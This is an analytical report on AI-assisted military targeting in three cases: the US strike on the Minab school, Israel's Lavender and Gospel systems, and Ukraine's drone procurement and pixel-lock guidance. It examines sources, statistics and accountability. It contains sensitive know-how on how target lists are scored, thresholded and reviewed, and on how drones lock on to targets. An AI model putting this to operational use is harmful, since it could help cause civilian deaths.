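The easiest safeguard is probably an automatic search of public maps, which some targeting experts recommended in the June investigation. It would produce false alarms, because maps contain errors and an enemy could invent a clinic online to protect a missile store. An analyst should therefore review each match before the target is deleted. If the search flagged 100 of 1,000 targets and each took an hour to review, ten analysts could finish in about ten hours. Because their own side chose when the war began, even very hurried staff could probably have found that time beforehand.

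These checks also affect how much blame each person deserves. Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the legal duty to verify requires. A junior reviewer who saw only the false record can fairly claim to have acted in good faith. If CNN's sources are right, commanders had been told that the data needed re-vetting, which makes their claim much weaker.

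### Database failure or reliance on AI

Semafor's Albergotti reported in March that people were to blame, not AI. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that Minab would have been a deliberate, preplanned target from a list Central Command had built over decades, and that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than human analysts, and that even a simple internet search could have prevented the strike.

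The dates support the first part of this argument, since the record became wrong around 2016, before Project Maven existed. No published evidence suggests that a detector mislabelled the school or that a language model invented the naval label. The second part is weaker, because an AI system prevents this kind of mistake only if someone has set it up to compare images or search the internet for each target. US forces were using the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform that day, and it did not prevent the strike.

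Bloomberg's September investigation gives AI a larger role. It cites officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review, who listed overreliance on AI as a cause alongside old intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. According to Erfan, MSS had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes, and the order for a very large first attack left staff much less time than in earlier wars. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected MSS to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", overstates this account, in which AI is one of several causes.

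The two explanations are compatible. The database failure explains why the record was false, and reliance on MSS may explain why nobody caught the error in the final days. They differ mainly over how much MSS had to do with fixed targets. Semafor's sources suggest it had little to do with them. But if staff used MSS to vet lists of prepared targets, as Bloomberg's officials say, it affected the step where someone could have found the mistake.

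Both groups of sources have weaknesses. Semafor's sources spoke less than three weeks after the strike and mostly described how targeting normally works. Bloomberg's sources had been involved in the review, but they were anonymous, and staff who approved a bad target have an obvious interest in saying they relied on the software. The CNN reports complicate their account, because if warnings about old data had already reached senior officers, a lack of warnings can't have been the whole problem. Possibly the junior staff expected an alert from MSS, while their superiors had received one from elsewhere and set it aside.

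Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If MSS was never meant to check the age of records, Palantir supplied what it had agreed to. But staff who see the software merge data from dozens of sources could easily assume that it also compares those sources. This is a form of automation bias, and a clearer contract would not prevent it unless someone also told the staff what the software doesn't check.

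After the strike, Palantir added functions to MSS that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it, and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". This suggests that such a check was technically possible, or nearly so, before the war, though adding it isn't an admission of fault, since companies often add safety features after accidents they did not cause. The Pentagon could have required the check in MSS. Testers could also have planted ten-year-old records in an exercise and learned within a day that MSS gave no warning about them and that staff expected one.

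The new functions need the same test. No public results appear to show how many stale records they catch or how many false alarms they raise. They could also make reviewers less careful. Suppose reviewers alone catch 50% of stale records. If the functions catch 80% and reviewers stop looking for the rest, the share that gets through falls from 50% to 20%. If reviewers keep looking, and are as good at finding the records the functions missed, it falls to 10%. But if the functions catch only 40% and reviewers stop looking, it rises to 60%.

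The strike also shaped the political debate. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth in March to ask how far the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran. On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. According to Oliverio, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three research institutions. None came from the Pentagon or Palantir, so members could not ask either of them at the hearing what MSS had displayed about Minab.

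The Minab strike partly supports critics who worry about the speed of AI targeting, since people seem to have bypassed the warnings out of haste. But the target record had been wrong for about ten years, and several reviews done without that time pressure had failed to correct it. A slower campaign would have saved the school only if someone had used the extra time to check sources other than the record.

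### The unpublished investigation

Cohen reports that within a week of the strike, US military analysts had completed the first two stages of a *battle damage assessment*, which determine whether a strike hit its target and what it damaged. The results indicated that the United States was responsible. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding of US responsibility and said that outdated targeting data may have led to the mistake. According to the public radio station Michigan Public (2026), the military opened a formal investigation, which was expected to take months and to include interviews with planners, commanders and the people who carried out the strike.

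After a notable strike, analysts, usually from DIA, normally carry out a third stage of damage assessment, reviewing all the relevant imagery and intelligence to establish what happened. Three sources told Cohen that by early July nobody had ordered this for Minab, and one described the Pentagon as being in "damage control". A year earlier, a third-stage DIA assessment of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted President Trump's claim that they had destroyed Iran's programme, and DIA's director later lost his job. But a US official told Cohen that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because a case this serious needed an investigator from outside Central Command and the agencies involved in the strike.

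The official's reason is partly sensible, because DIA runs the database that contained the false record and should not be the only judge of what went wrong. But the findings the investigator submitted to Central Command in April stayed there. The official said Central Command needed to investigate further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Meanwhile, Cohen's sources said, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, although the information could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran. An earlier correction about Minab had failed to reach the people who needed it because two systems weren't linked, but this time Central Command deliberately restricted access.

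Members of both parties have asked for the findings. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told AP that Congress had not received enough information and expected a full report. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) covered another demand on 13 July, in which about two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account of what went wrong and what the Pentagon was doing to prevent it from happening again. Trump has said at different times that he did not think the United States was responsible, that old intelligence was a possible cause, and that no report could be conclusive. By comparison, the Pentagon took responsibility for the 2021 Kabul drone strike in less than a month.

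In October 2026, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the Pentagon's report on the strike would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. The report had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also covered the delay. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report.

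A useful report would need to include technical details that the leaks leave out: the date of the last change to the Minab record, the names of the systems that held the 2019 note and the warnings, what MSS displayed to the people who approved the target, and whether anyone had told the staff that MSS did not check for stale data. These answers matter to every command that uses MIDB and MSS, because its own target lists may have the same gap.

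## Israel's Lavender and Gospel: from a sample check to mass use

In Gaza, the Israeli military has used software to propose thousands of targets, which intelligence officers say included individual people. The two best-known programs are Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender, which scores people by how closely they resemble known militants. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, gives the fullest account of Lavender and draws on anonymous interviews with six intelligence officers. They said that staff checked several hundred of its names by hand and judged about 90% correct, and that the military then let officers act on the list without examining the evidence behind each name. The military denies this.

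### Gospel and the supply of targets

The military openly acknowledges Gospel, or *Habsora* in Hebrew. In November 2023, weeks after the Hamas attack that started the war, it said the program helped to produce targets quickly. In the wars of 2014 and 2021, the air force had run out of worthwhile targets, according to former intelligence officers quoted in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, proposed a remedy in a 2021 book, imagining 80,000 targets prepared before a war and 1,500 new ones every day during it, according to a passage quoted in Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare*.

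Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview that the military once created about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said its AI-based targeting centre produced 100 a day in 2021. The military had struck 15,000 targets in 35 days by 10 November 2023, or about 430 a day.

According to the NZ Herald, algorithms search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for possible targets, an analyst vets the results, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank. A former military leader who worked on the systems said that image recognition could take 30 minutes, instead of a week, to search years of satellite images for signs of a buried rocket launcher.

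Gospel's list also depends on what its users count as a target. Sources told +972 Magazine that the military bombed "power targets", such as high-rises, banks and universities, mainly to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. One source, who had served in earlier campaigns, said his team had to look for tall buildings with half a floor that they could attribute to Hamas. In the first five days of the war, the military classed 1,329 of its 2,687 targets as power targets. Better software would not have prevented such strikes, because it would only have found more buildings that met these criteria. A soldier in the targeting centre told the magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

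### How a person gets onto Lavender's list

In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, Unit 8200's head of data science described a program "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch (2024) believes it was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology, and identifies the method as *positive-unlabelled learning*. Engineers label the records of people the military already considers militants and leave everyone else's unlabelled. The training program looks for features more common in the labelled group. Sariel's book gives examples, including sharing a chat group with a known militant and changing phones or addresses often. The model then scores nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. Officers choose a threshold, and anyone above it becomes a potential target.

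The training labels matter because the unlabelled group is not a group of confirmed civilians. It also contains every militant whom the military hasn't yet identified. One common way to allow for this is the formula

chance of being a militant = (chance of already having a label) / *c*,

where *c* is the share of all militants whom the military has already labelled. Suppose that 10% of the people with a certain set of features have a label. If the military has labelled 20% of all militants, the formula gives each of these people a 50% chance of being one. If it has labelled 40%, the chance is only 25%. The result therefore depends on a guess about how many militants remain unknown.

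The formula also assumes that the labelled militants are typical of the rest. Whether Lavender uses this formula is not public, but any method needs a similar assumption. A senior officer told +972 that before the war Israel didn't routinely track junior operatives, who later made up most of the list. A model trained on the contacts and habits of better-known militants could easily be worse at recognising junior ones.

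Some labels may have been wrong. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. A model trained on rescue workers' phone calls will give high scores to other rescue workers.

Officers can lengthen or shorten the list by moving the threshold, without changing the model. An officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days with too few targets they attacked at a lower threshold, because superiors kept demanding more. At times, a wider definition of who counted as an operative brought in police officers and civil defence staff.

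The military then linked each person to a home. A program called Where's Daddy? tracked phones and alerted an officer when a marked person seemed to have entered the family house. This introduces two more possible errors: someone else may be carrying the phone, or the person may leave before the bomb falls. If the name, the phone and the timing are each right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three are right in 73% of cases. +972's sources said bombs sometimes hit a house when the intended target was not there.

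### The evidence and the denial

According to the officers, the check of a random sample took place about two weeks into the war. The list had about 37,000 names at its peak. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify "terrorist operatives" or to predict whether someone is one. It called the tool "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. Under IDF directives, analysts must independently verify every target. UPI (2024) reported that a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, also defended Lavender as a means of collecting and analysing information.

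| Claim | Evidence for it | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Gospel speeds up the production of targets | Official statements | Confirms it |
| Unit 8200 had a program that scored people by resemblance to known militants | Recording and slides of the 2023 lecture; anonymous officers | Denies using AI to predict who is a terrorist |
| A check of several hundred names found 90% correct and led to broad approval | Anonymous officers | Says analysts must verify each target |
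| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four anonymous officers | Denies that such a kill list exists |
| A review took about 20 seconds | One anonymous officer, on his own practice | Says analysts must verify each target |

The lecture is hard to reconcile with the denial. The speaker said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold", although he added that people make the final decisions. An intelligence officer separately told the Associated Press that Lavender ranks people from 0 to 100. There is therefore good evidence that a scoring program exists. Only testimony supports the claims about how officers used it, but the military's response mostly describes what its directives require, and officers under pressure may not have followed them.

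The testimony also leaves some of the timing unclear. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came two weeks into the war. Another said tens of thousands of names went into the tracking programs some weeks later. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the military's use of AI has been more about speed than accuracy. It also cautions that outsiders can't fully test the claims without access to the systems.

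### What a few hundred names can establish

Suppose the sample contained 300 names, of which 270 were correct. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) ≈ 0.034,

or about 3.4 percentage points either way. The true accuracy of the list was then probably between 86.6% and 93.4%. An error rate of 10% over 37,000 names is 3,700 people, and the margin gives a range from about 2,400 to 5,000. These are people wrongly on the list, and it is not known how many of them the military attacked.

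The sample check was a respectable measurement, but its result applied only to the list the staff had sampled, and that list kept changing.

Suppose that at the time of the check 20,000 people were above the threshold, and 90% of them were militants. Officers then lower the threshold, adding 17,000 people who resemble militants less closely. Only 60% of this group are militants. The list now has 37,000 names and 8,800 errors, an error rate of 24%, even though the original check was accurate. The published testimony does not link the 90% and the 37,000 to the same threshold, so the figure of 3,700 errors could be far too low.

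New data can have the same effect. During the war, people fled their homes, lost their phones or gave them to relatives, so a link between a phone number and a name that was right in early October could be wrong by November.

An average can also hide a group for which the program is nearly always wrong. If civil defence workers made up 5% of the list, a sample of 300 would include about 15 of them. If all 15 were errors, along with 15 of the other 285 names, the measured accuracy would still be 90%. The staff would have had to check a separate sample of each group to find such a problem.

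It is also unclear what "correct" meant. According to +972, the check tested for affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed police and office workers. If the checkers counted any such link as correct, the share of actual fighters was lower. If they relied on the same phone records as the program, they would have repeated some of its mistakes.

Estimates of the total number of militants offer a rough test of the 90% figure. +972 Magazine gave an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. If that was right and all 37,000 names were meant to be Hamas members, at most 81% could have been correct. But the estimate may have been too low. According to an article on Progressive Hub, a military intelligence database, whose existence the army has confirmed, lists 47,653 people as active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. With that many militants, 90% of the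 names could have been correct, but Lavender would have had to find about 70% of all the militants.

Sources told the article's reporters that the database draws on the groups' own internal documents. If so, the military could compare Lavender's old lists with it, name by name, and estimate the error rate much better than it could from a few hundred manual checks. Staff checked several hundred names in the first two weeks of the war, so they could presumably also have repeated the check on a sample of the newly added names each time the threshold fell.

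### Twenty seconds

At 20 seconds a name, one person could check a list of 37,000 in about 206 hours. B. checked dozens of names a day. He listened for a male voice, because he reasoned that the armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. This check could not catch a civilian man listed by mistake. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes were of this kind and arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man.

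More time would have helped only if officers had used it to examine the underlying intelligence, which they said nobody required them to do. B. said he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

A named witness gives some support to the general picture. Tal Mimran, a former reserve legal officer in the Israeli military, told the Associated Press that up to 20 people once needed a day or more to review and approve a single strike, and that the military now approves hundreds a week. He described the whole process, including legal review, so his account doesn't confirm the 20-second figure. He also worried that some officers may be afraid of contradicting the machine and turning out to be wrong.

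B. still defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, since angry people make bad judgments and a program applies the same rule to everyone. But to support it, the military would need to know how often human analysts were wrong about the same names, and no such figure is public. The program also did not keep anger and haste out of the process, because people chose the threshold and, according to B., superiors shouted for more targets.

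Another officer argued that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time. On that reasoning, the military kept its careful checks for commanders and dropped them for lower-ranking targets, even though it knew less about these people.

### When the name is right

Suppose the military bombs 100 houses, each holding one man marked as a militant and ten civilians, and everyone inside dies. If 90 of the marked men are militants, the strikes kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. With a perfect list, the military would spare the ten houses where the marked man was not a militant, and the 110 civilians in them, but the other 900 civilians would still die.

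These proportions come from an example that one officer gave +972. Two sources said that in the first weeks the military allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, without weighing each case. B. said the limit later fell to five and then rose again. The IDF replied that it assesses the expected military advantage and civilian harm of every strike individually, and does not attack when the harm would be excessive.

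Under the law of war, a member of an organised armed group is generally a lawful target. The attacker must still take feasible precautions and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. A fixed allowance for civilian harm can't meet that test by itself, because the advantage of killing a particular junior fighter varies and may be very small. Human Rights Watch points out that the law presumes a person is a civilian when their identity is in doubt, whereas officers using a suspicion score may presume the opposite. The law sets no minimum accuracy rate, so nobody can say in general whether 90% is enough. But an officer who could have resolved a doubt about a target with an hour's work has a weak excuse for relying on an average.

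The introduction to *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the German site netzpolitik.org's interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, cites an analysis that found Lavender in violation of humanitarian law. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The testimony partly supports this, since a list of names and a casualty limit let officers approve each strike by the rules. But commanders set the limit and chose to attack people at home, and the software made it practicable to carry out that policy on a large scale.

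### A mistranslation and an exam list

Errors can enter a person's file before any program calculates a score. In an Associated Press report published in 2025, an intelligence officer described a translation error involving an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip of a rocket-propelled grenade launcher. The software chose the wrong meaning, and the person checking the translation initially missed it. The officer noticed only because he happened to be there. People who had merely talked about payments could have ended up on target lists.

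He also found a spreadsheet titled "finals" attached to several people's profiles. It listed at least 1,000 high school students taking exams and was the only incriminating item in those profiles. One bad file like this could have added a thousand wrong names at once, long after a sample check. That would be more than a quarter of the 3,700 errors implied by a 10% error rate.

Both stories come from one anonymous officer, who caught the error in time in each case. The military says an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target. The first case suggests this rule helps but does not always work, especially if the reviewer reads the translation without listening to the recording.

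### Commercial suppliers

Some of the processing runs on American companies' technology. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, report that the military uses Microsoft's Azure cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. Staff can then cross-check the results with Israel's own targeting systems. This description comes from an intelligence officer. The evidence for the scale of use is stronger, because the reporters saw internal company data. The military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack, and the amount of data it stored on Microsoft's servers had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024. The company data did not show which OpenAI models the military used, or how much they contributed to any target.

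One three-year contract between Microsoft and Israel's defence ministry was worth $133 million, according to a document the Associated Press reviewed. Google and Amazon supply cloud and AI services under a separate $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus.

OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its general-purpose transcription and translation model, can produce sentences that nobody spoke. It is not known whether the Israeli military used Whisper, but any transcription tool with this flaw could add incriminating words to a civilian's file.

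Suppliers have little control over such uses. The Israeli military bought OpenAI's models through Microsoft, and OpenAI said it had no partnership with the military. A former Google engineer described testing a type of cloud so isolated that Google could not see what its customers stored there. In September 2025, after press reports about surveillance of Palestinians, Microsoft announced it had disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

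A military can also build its own tools. Unit 8200 has trained a model similar to ChatGPT on intercepted Palestinian calls and messages, with help from reservists who had worked at Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to The Guardian's *Israel/OPT* (2025). A supplier's terms of use would not restrict a model that the military owns and runs.

### Investigating a strike and investigating a list

In November 2023 an Israeli air strike hit a car in southern Lebanon, killing three girls and their grandmother. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that AI had probably pinpointed a house that the car later left, and that the mistake could have happened at any stage. The military expressed sorrow and said it had examined the incident. It denied using AI in the strike itself but would not say whether AI had helped to select the target.

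The military has also opened criminal investigations into killings in Gaza, including those of the Palestinian child Hind Rajab and a group of paramedics, PBS reported. It decided against criminal action over the deaths of four Doctors Without Borders staff. Such investigations examine what soldiers and commanders did in one incident. They are poorly suited to finding a fault in a target list, because each officer may have followed the procedure and the harmful decision may have been a change of threshold weeks earlier. An inquiry into that decision would need the original sample, the checkers' definition of a correct name, and a dated record of every threshold the officers used.

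## Ukraine: units choose tools and test them at the front

Israeli officers worked from target lists produced by a central intelligence organisation. Ukraine's defence ministry also runs central software, including the map its forces use to track the enemy, but hundreds of combat units choose many of their own drones and the guidance software inside them. They buy these partly with points earned for hits proven on video. Combat shows whether a drone can hit something despite jamming, and supporters argue that this system makes the front the best testing ground there is. But combat is much worse for learning how often crews hit the wrong thing.

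### A store where units spend points

Brave1, a government agency that supports defence technology companies, runs an online store called Brave1 Market, where units have been able to spend combat points since August 2025. A unit orders a product directly from the manufacturer, and the state handles payment and delivery, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*. A small firm can therefore make its first sale by convincing one brigade. The ministry uses the orders, together with combat data, to decide what to buy centrally.

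In the first year, more than 400 units ordered equipment worth $1 billion, and in-stock items arrived in seven days on average, according to the ministry's *Troops have placed $1 billion in orders in the first year*. By late September 2026, units had ordered over 590,000 drones since January, most often interceptors, which shoot down other drones (Ukrinform, *Військові цьогоріч замовили понад 590 тисяч дронів на Brave1 Market*, 2026). The state still buys most drones centrally. In October, units' own orders made up a fifth of the drones its procurement agency bought (Mukhina, *Fifteen months ago, Ukraine's online arms store for front-line units didn't exist*, 2026).

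By November, orders had passed $2 billion and the store's range had grown to 1,800 items, according to Mukhina's *What do front-line units pick most* (2026). Points alone probably don't explain the second billion, because orders in June, a record month, were only a little over $100 million. Since July, units have also been able to spend their own budgets in the store, as Delo.ua reported in *Підрозділи зможуть купувати товари на Brave1 Market за власні кошти*.

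The points scheme began as a trial in August 2024. To claim a hit, a crew submits at least two videos, normally one from the attacking drone and one from another drone filming the result. A state innovation fund checks the claims, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defenders have neutralized over 260,000 enemy UAVs*. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game, with points and prizes for kills* (2026) calls the point values classified, but Brave1's director, Andrii Hrytseniuk, gave the defence publisher Janes some examples. Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement* reports that a crew earns 12 points for an enemy casualty, 20 for immobilising a tank and 40 for destroying one. Reconnaissance, supply runs and evacuations also earn points.

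Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) equates the National Guard's 1.7 million points to $195 million, which works out to about $115 a point. At that rate, a crew earns about $1,400 of equipment for each casualty it inflicts. Inflicting one cost an average of $3,032 in June, according to the ministry's *Mission Control data*, so even a successful unit needs more supplies than its points can buy.

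A product can also change after crews receive it. The Bumblebee, a small attack drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, went through combat trials with several brigades from the winter of 2024–25. The manufacturer's engineers were on call, and its developers analysed data from each flight and sent software updates that crews downloaded remotely, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). An early attack hit the entrance to a root cellar. In January 2025 a Bumblebee stopped a moving truck, and in April two of them disabled an armoured vehicle that carried a jammer. Published accounts don't mention anyone outside the company testing an update before crews flew with it.

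### Who confirms the target

Delta, the shared battlefield map, combines drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images. Volunteers created it in the years after 2014, and it became the military's standard system in 2025. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) gives a first-hand account of a regiment using it from an underground command post. Frames on the video marked Russian equipment in green, Ukrainian forces in blue, and objects that were hard to tell apart in orange, which at least warns the viewer that the identification is uncertain. When a red frame appeared around a running Russian soldier, a duty officer logged his coordinates, and three attack drones were in the air within minutes. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and the video to two other units. A battalion chief of staff said the time from reporting a position to firing the first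 artillery rounds had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five.

The frames come from detectors such as the ministry's own Avengers, which searches live video for vehicles and military equipment. James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine, describes the next step in the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. A person looks at each alert and classifies the object only as precisely as the evidence allows, for example as "car" or "unknown". They then publish it to the map with the image, the time and their user name. The commander responsible for that area can order a strike without asking a distant headquarters. Anyone who doubts the report can message the person who made it, which would have been hard for anyone reviewing the Minab record.

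Many drones have *pixel lock* for the last part of the flight. The pilot places a cursor on an object on the screen and hands over control to software, which steers the drone into it. The pilot confirms the target before the handover but may be unable to intervene afterwards. When a Bumblebee crew attacked a warehouse near the Russian border, they lost the signal during the dive and the drone continued without them.

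The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics extended the range of its pixel lock from 400 metres to 2,000 metres by summer 2025. The longer range protects the attack from jamming, but it also leaves more time between the pilot's decision and the drone's arrival. At 70 miles an hour, a drone covers 400 metres in about 13 seconds and 2,000 metres in just over a minute. In that minute, a soldier could surrender or a civilian could walk up to a parked truck.

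Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it always leaves the final strike decision to a human operator. Ihor Matviyuk of Aero Center said this was to protect civilians, but he also favours "using the human element less and less" in operating drones.

These companies have operators give approval, although the technology no longer requires it. The New York Times reported that some weapons in Ukraine can already identify targets at the end of a flight without human involvement. One company, X-Drone, has trained software to find a stationary target, such as an oil tank, and hit it without a pilot.

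Drones that fly far behind the front are the least clear case. The ministry says AI helps them identify targets in the final phase of flight (Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026)). Footage of one such drone, the Hornet, appears to show software ranking trucks and an operator approving the choice, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO-Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics*. The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* reports that Ukraine's campaign reaches trucks and fuel tankers as far as 150 miles behind the lines. A truck that far back is more likely to be civilian than one near the trenches, so operator approval matters more there. Pilots may also find it hardest to keep a connection on these flights.

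### From battlefield video to training data

Delta carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, according to the ministry's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026). Crews' routine work can supply labels for training. A reviewer who classifies an object as a howitzer has in effect labelled the frame, and video of the hit may show whether the label was right. Companies also collect footage from their own operations or from social media. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how the military can select relevant data for a company and let it train models in a protected environment.

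On 12 March 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could train models on the data too. It contains millions of frames from tens of thousands of flights, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026). In return, Ukraine expects faster progress on its own autonomous systems. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, see the data as a source of bargaining power. Britain signed an agreement in August that gives it access to the data, and is considering using it to identify targets, according to Rozouvan's *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (2026).

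Partners will get footage of real smoke, mud and camouflage, which are hard to stage. But if most of the frames show Russian equipment filmed from small drones over Ukrainian fields, a detector trained on them would still face distribution shift when used in a city, at sea or on satellite images.

As is usual with such data, it also leaves out enemy troops and equipment that neither the software nor a person noticed. Delta provides an unusual way to fill part of this gap because it groups successive sightings of the same object. If a second crew finds a howitzer that the detector missed an hour earlier, staff could go back and label it in the earlier video, though whether they do so is not public.

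### How models age at the front

Russian forces constantly try to make these models obsolete. Both sides have covered vehicles with nets, grates and welded cages, and the armoured vehicle that the Bumblebees disabled had many such attachments. The ministry retrains Avengers on new data, including images of camouflaged tanks, according to its *12,000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*. In October 2025 it was still working on detection at night (United24 Media's *AI-Powered Battle Network*).

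The mix of targets has also changed. Hrytseniuk told The Washington Post that Russian forces pulled their equipment back from the front and came to rely on small groups of infantry. Avengers mainly detects vehicles and equipment, so its score on a vehicle test could stay the same while it finds a smaller share of the targets crews need to see.

The season can also affect how well a tool appears to work. Russian losses tend to rise in autumn and winter, when troops have less natural cover, so a detector that a unit first tries in November may seem better than an equally good one it first tries in June.

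Jamming weakens both the video feed and the pilot's control, which is one reason to run the software on the drone. The small models that run on cheap onboard chips are also quick to retrain, according to CSIS. NORDA, founded in 2024, was on the fifth version of its software by summer 2025. No update schedule for Avengers appears to be public.

### The published hit rates

The best-known baseline comes from a Ukrainian official who spoke to Reuters in 2024 about FPV drones, which pilots fly through video goggles. The Christian Science Monitor relayed the figures. Breaking Defense (2025) reported how much AI guidance might improve such rates. The table's other figures come from a Bumblebee sales pamphlet that The New York Times quoted, from the ministry's *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*, and from Matviyuk.

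| Figure | Who gave it | Conditions stated |
|---|---|---|
| 30–50% of FPV attacks hit, and as few as 10% for new pilots | Ukrainian official, 2024 | Jamming the main problem |
| About 80% would hit with AI | The same official | None; a forecast |
| AI-guided drones are three or four times as likely to hit | Breaking Defense | None |
| Over 70% direct hits with autonomous guidance | Bumblebee's manufacturer | None |
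| Avengers finds 70% of enemy equipment, in 2.2 seconds | Ministry of Defence | Equipment in video streams |
| Automatic targeting captures less than half of targets | Aero Center's director | Camouflaged targets at the front |

None of these figures is a measured rate with a stated sample size. The threefold or fourfold improvement can't apply to a crew that already hits 40% of its targets, because three times 40% is more than 100%. It could be true for new pilots or under heavy jamming. The manufacturer's 70% is a marketing claim that doesn't include the number of flights or the kinds of target.

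The ministry's 70% figure for Avengers is presumably recall, and the ministry has not published a false-alarm rate. If each of the 75,000 daily streams produced one false alert, people would have to reject 75,000 a day. Officials quoted 70% in October 2025 and Andreasen gave the same figure in 2026, so it may describe an old version of the model.

Accounts from the front are mixed on how well AI-guided weapons work. Andreasen writes that experienced pilots often fly the final attack by hand because they kill more reliably that way and can see when the software has locked on to the wrong thing. Technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled control. But a pilot who struck what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away said his team "simply could not hit it" without AI guidance (Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use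 AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025)).

These accounts are consistent if the best method depends on jamming. Suppose a skilled pilot hits 60% of targets with a good signal and 10% with a jammed one, while pixel lock hits 45% in both cases. The pilot does better overall as long as jamming affects less than 30% of attacks. Compared with a new pilot, pixel lock would do better at a much lower rate of jamming.

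Using ordinary combat records to compare the two methods would be misleading, though, because pilots tend to switch to pixel lock when the signal is already failing. They therefore use the software in the hardest attacks, which makes its hit rate look worse than it should.

### Whether combat is the best test

Andreasen wants the US Army to license Delta, and argues that no laboratory test or American competition could reproduce its four years of use in a large war. His case is strong, because an enemy whose life depends on stopping a drone jams signals more inventively than anyone on a training range. Combat also supplies a great many trials. Ukrinform reports that Ukraine's forces approved 650 types of unmanned aircraft for use between January and September 2026. Giving each type 300 formal trials would take 195,000 flights, about as many as the hits Delta confirmed in June.

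Critics often object that combat records leave out failures, which was a fair criticism of the original points scheme. In *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025), a pilot said that crews often lacked one of the two videos because a camera failed before impact or the second drone was in use elsewhere. Another soldier said that missions 10 or 15 kilometres behind Russian lines didn't count because nobody could confirm the results.

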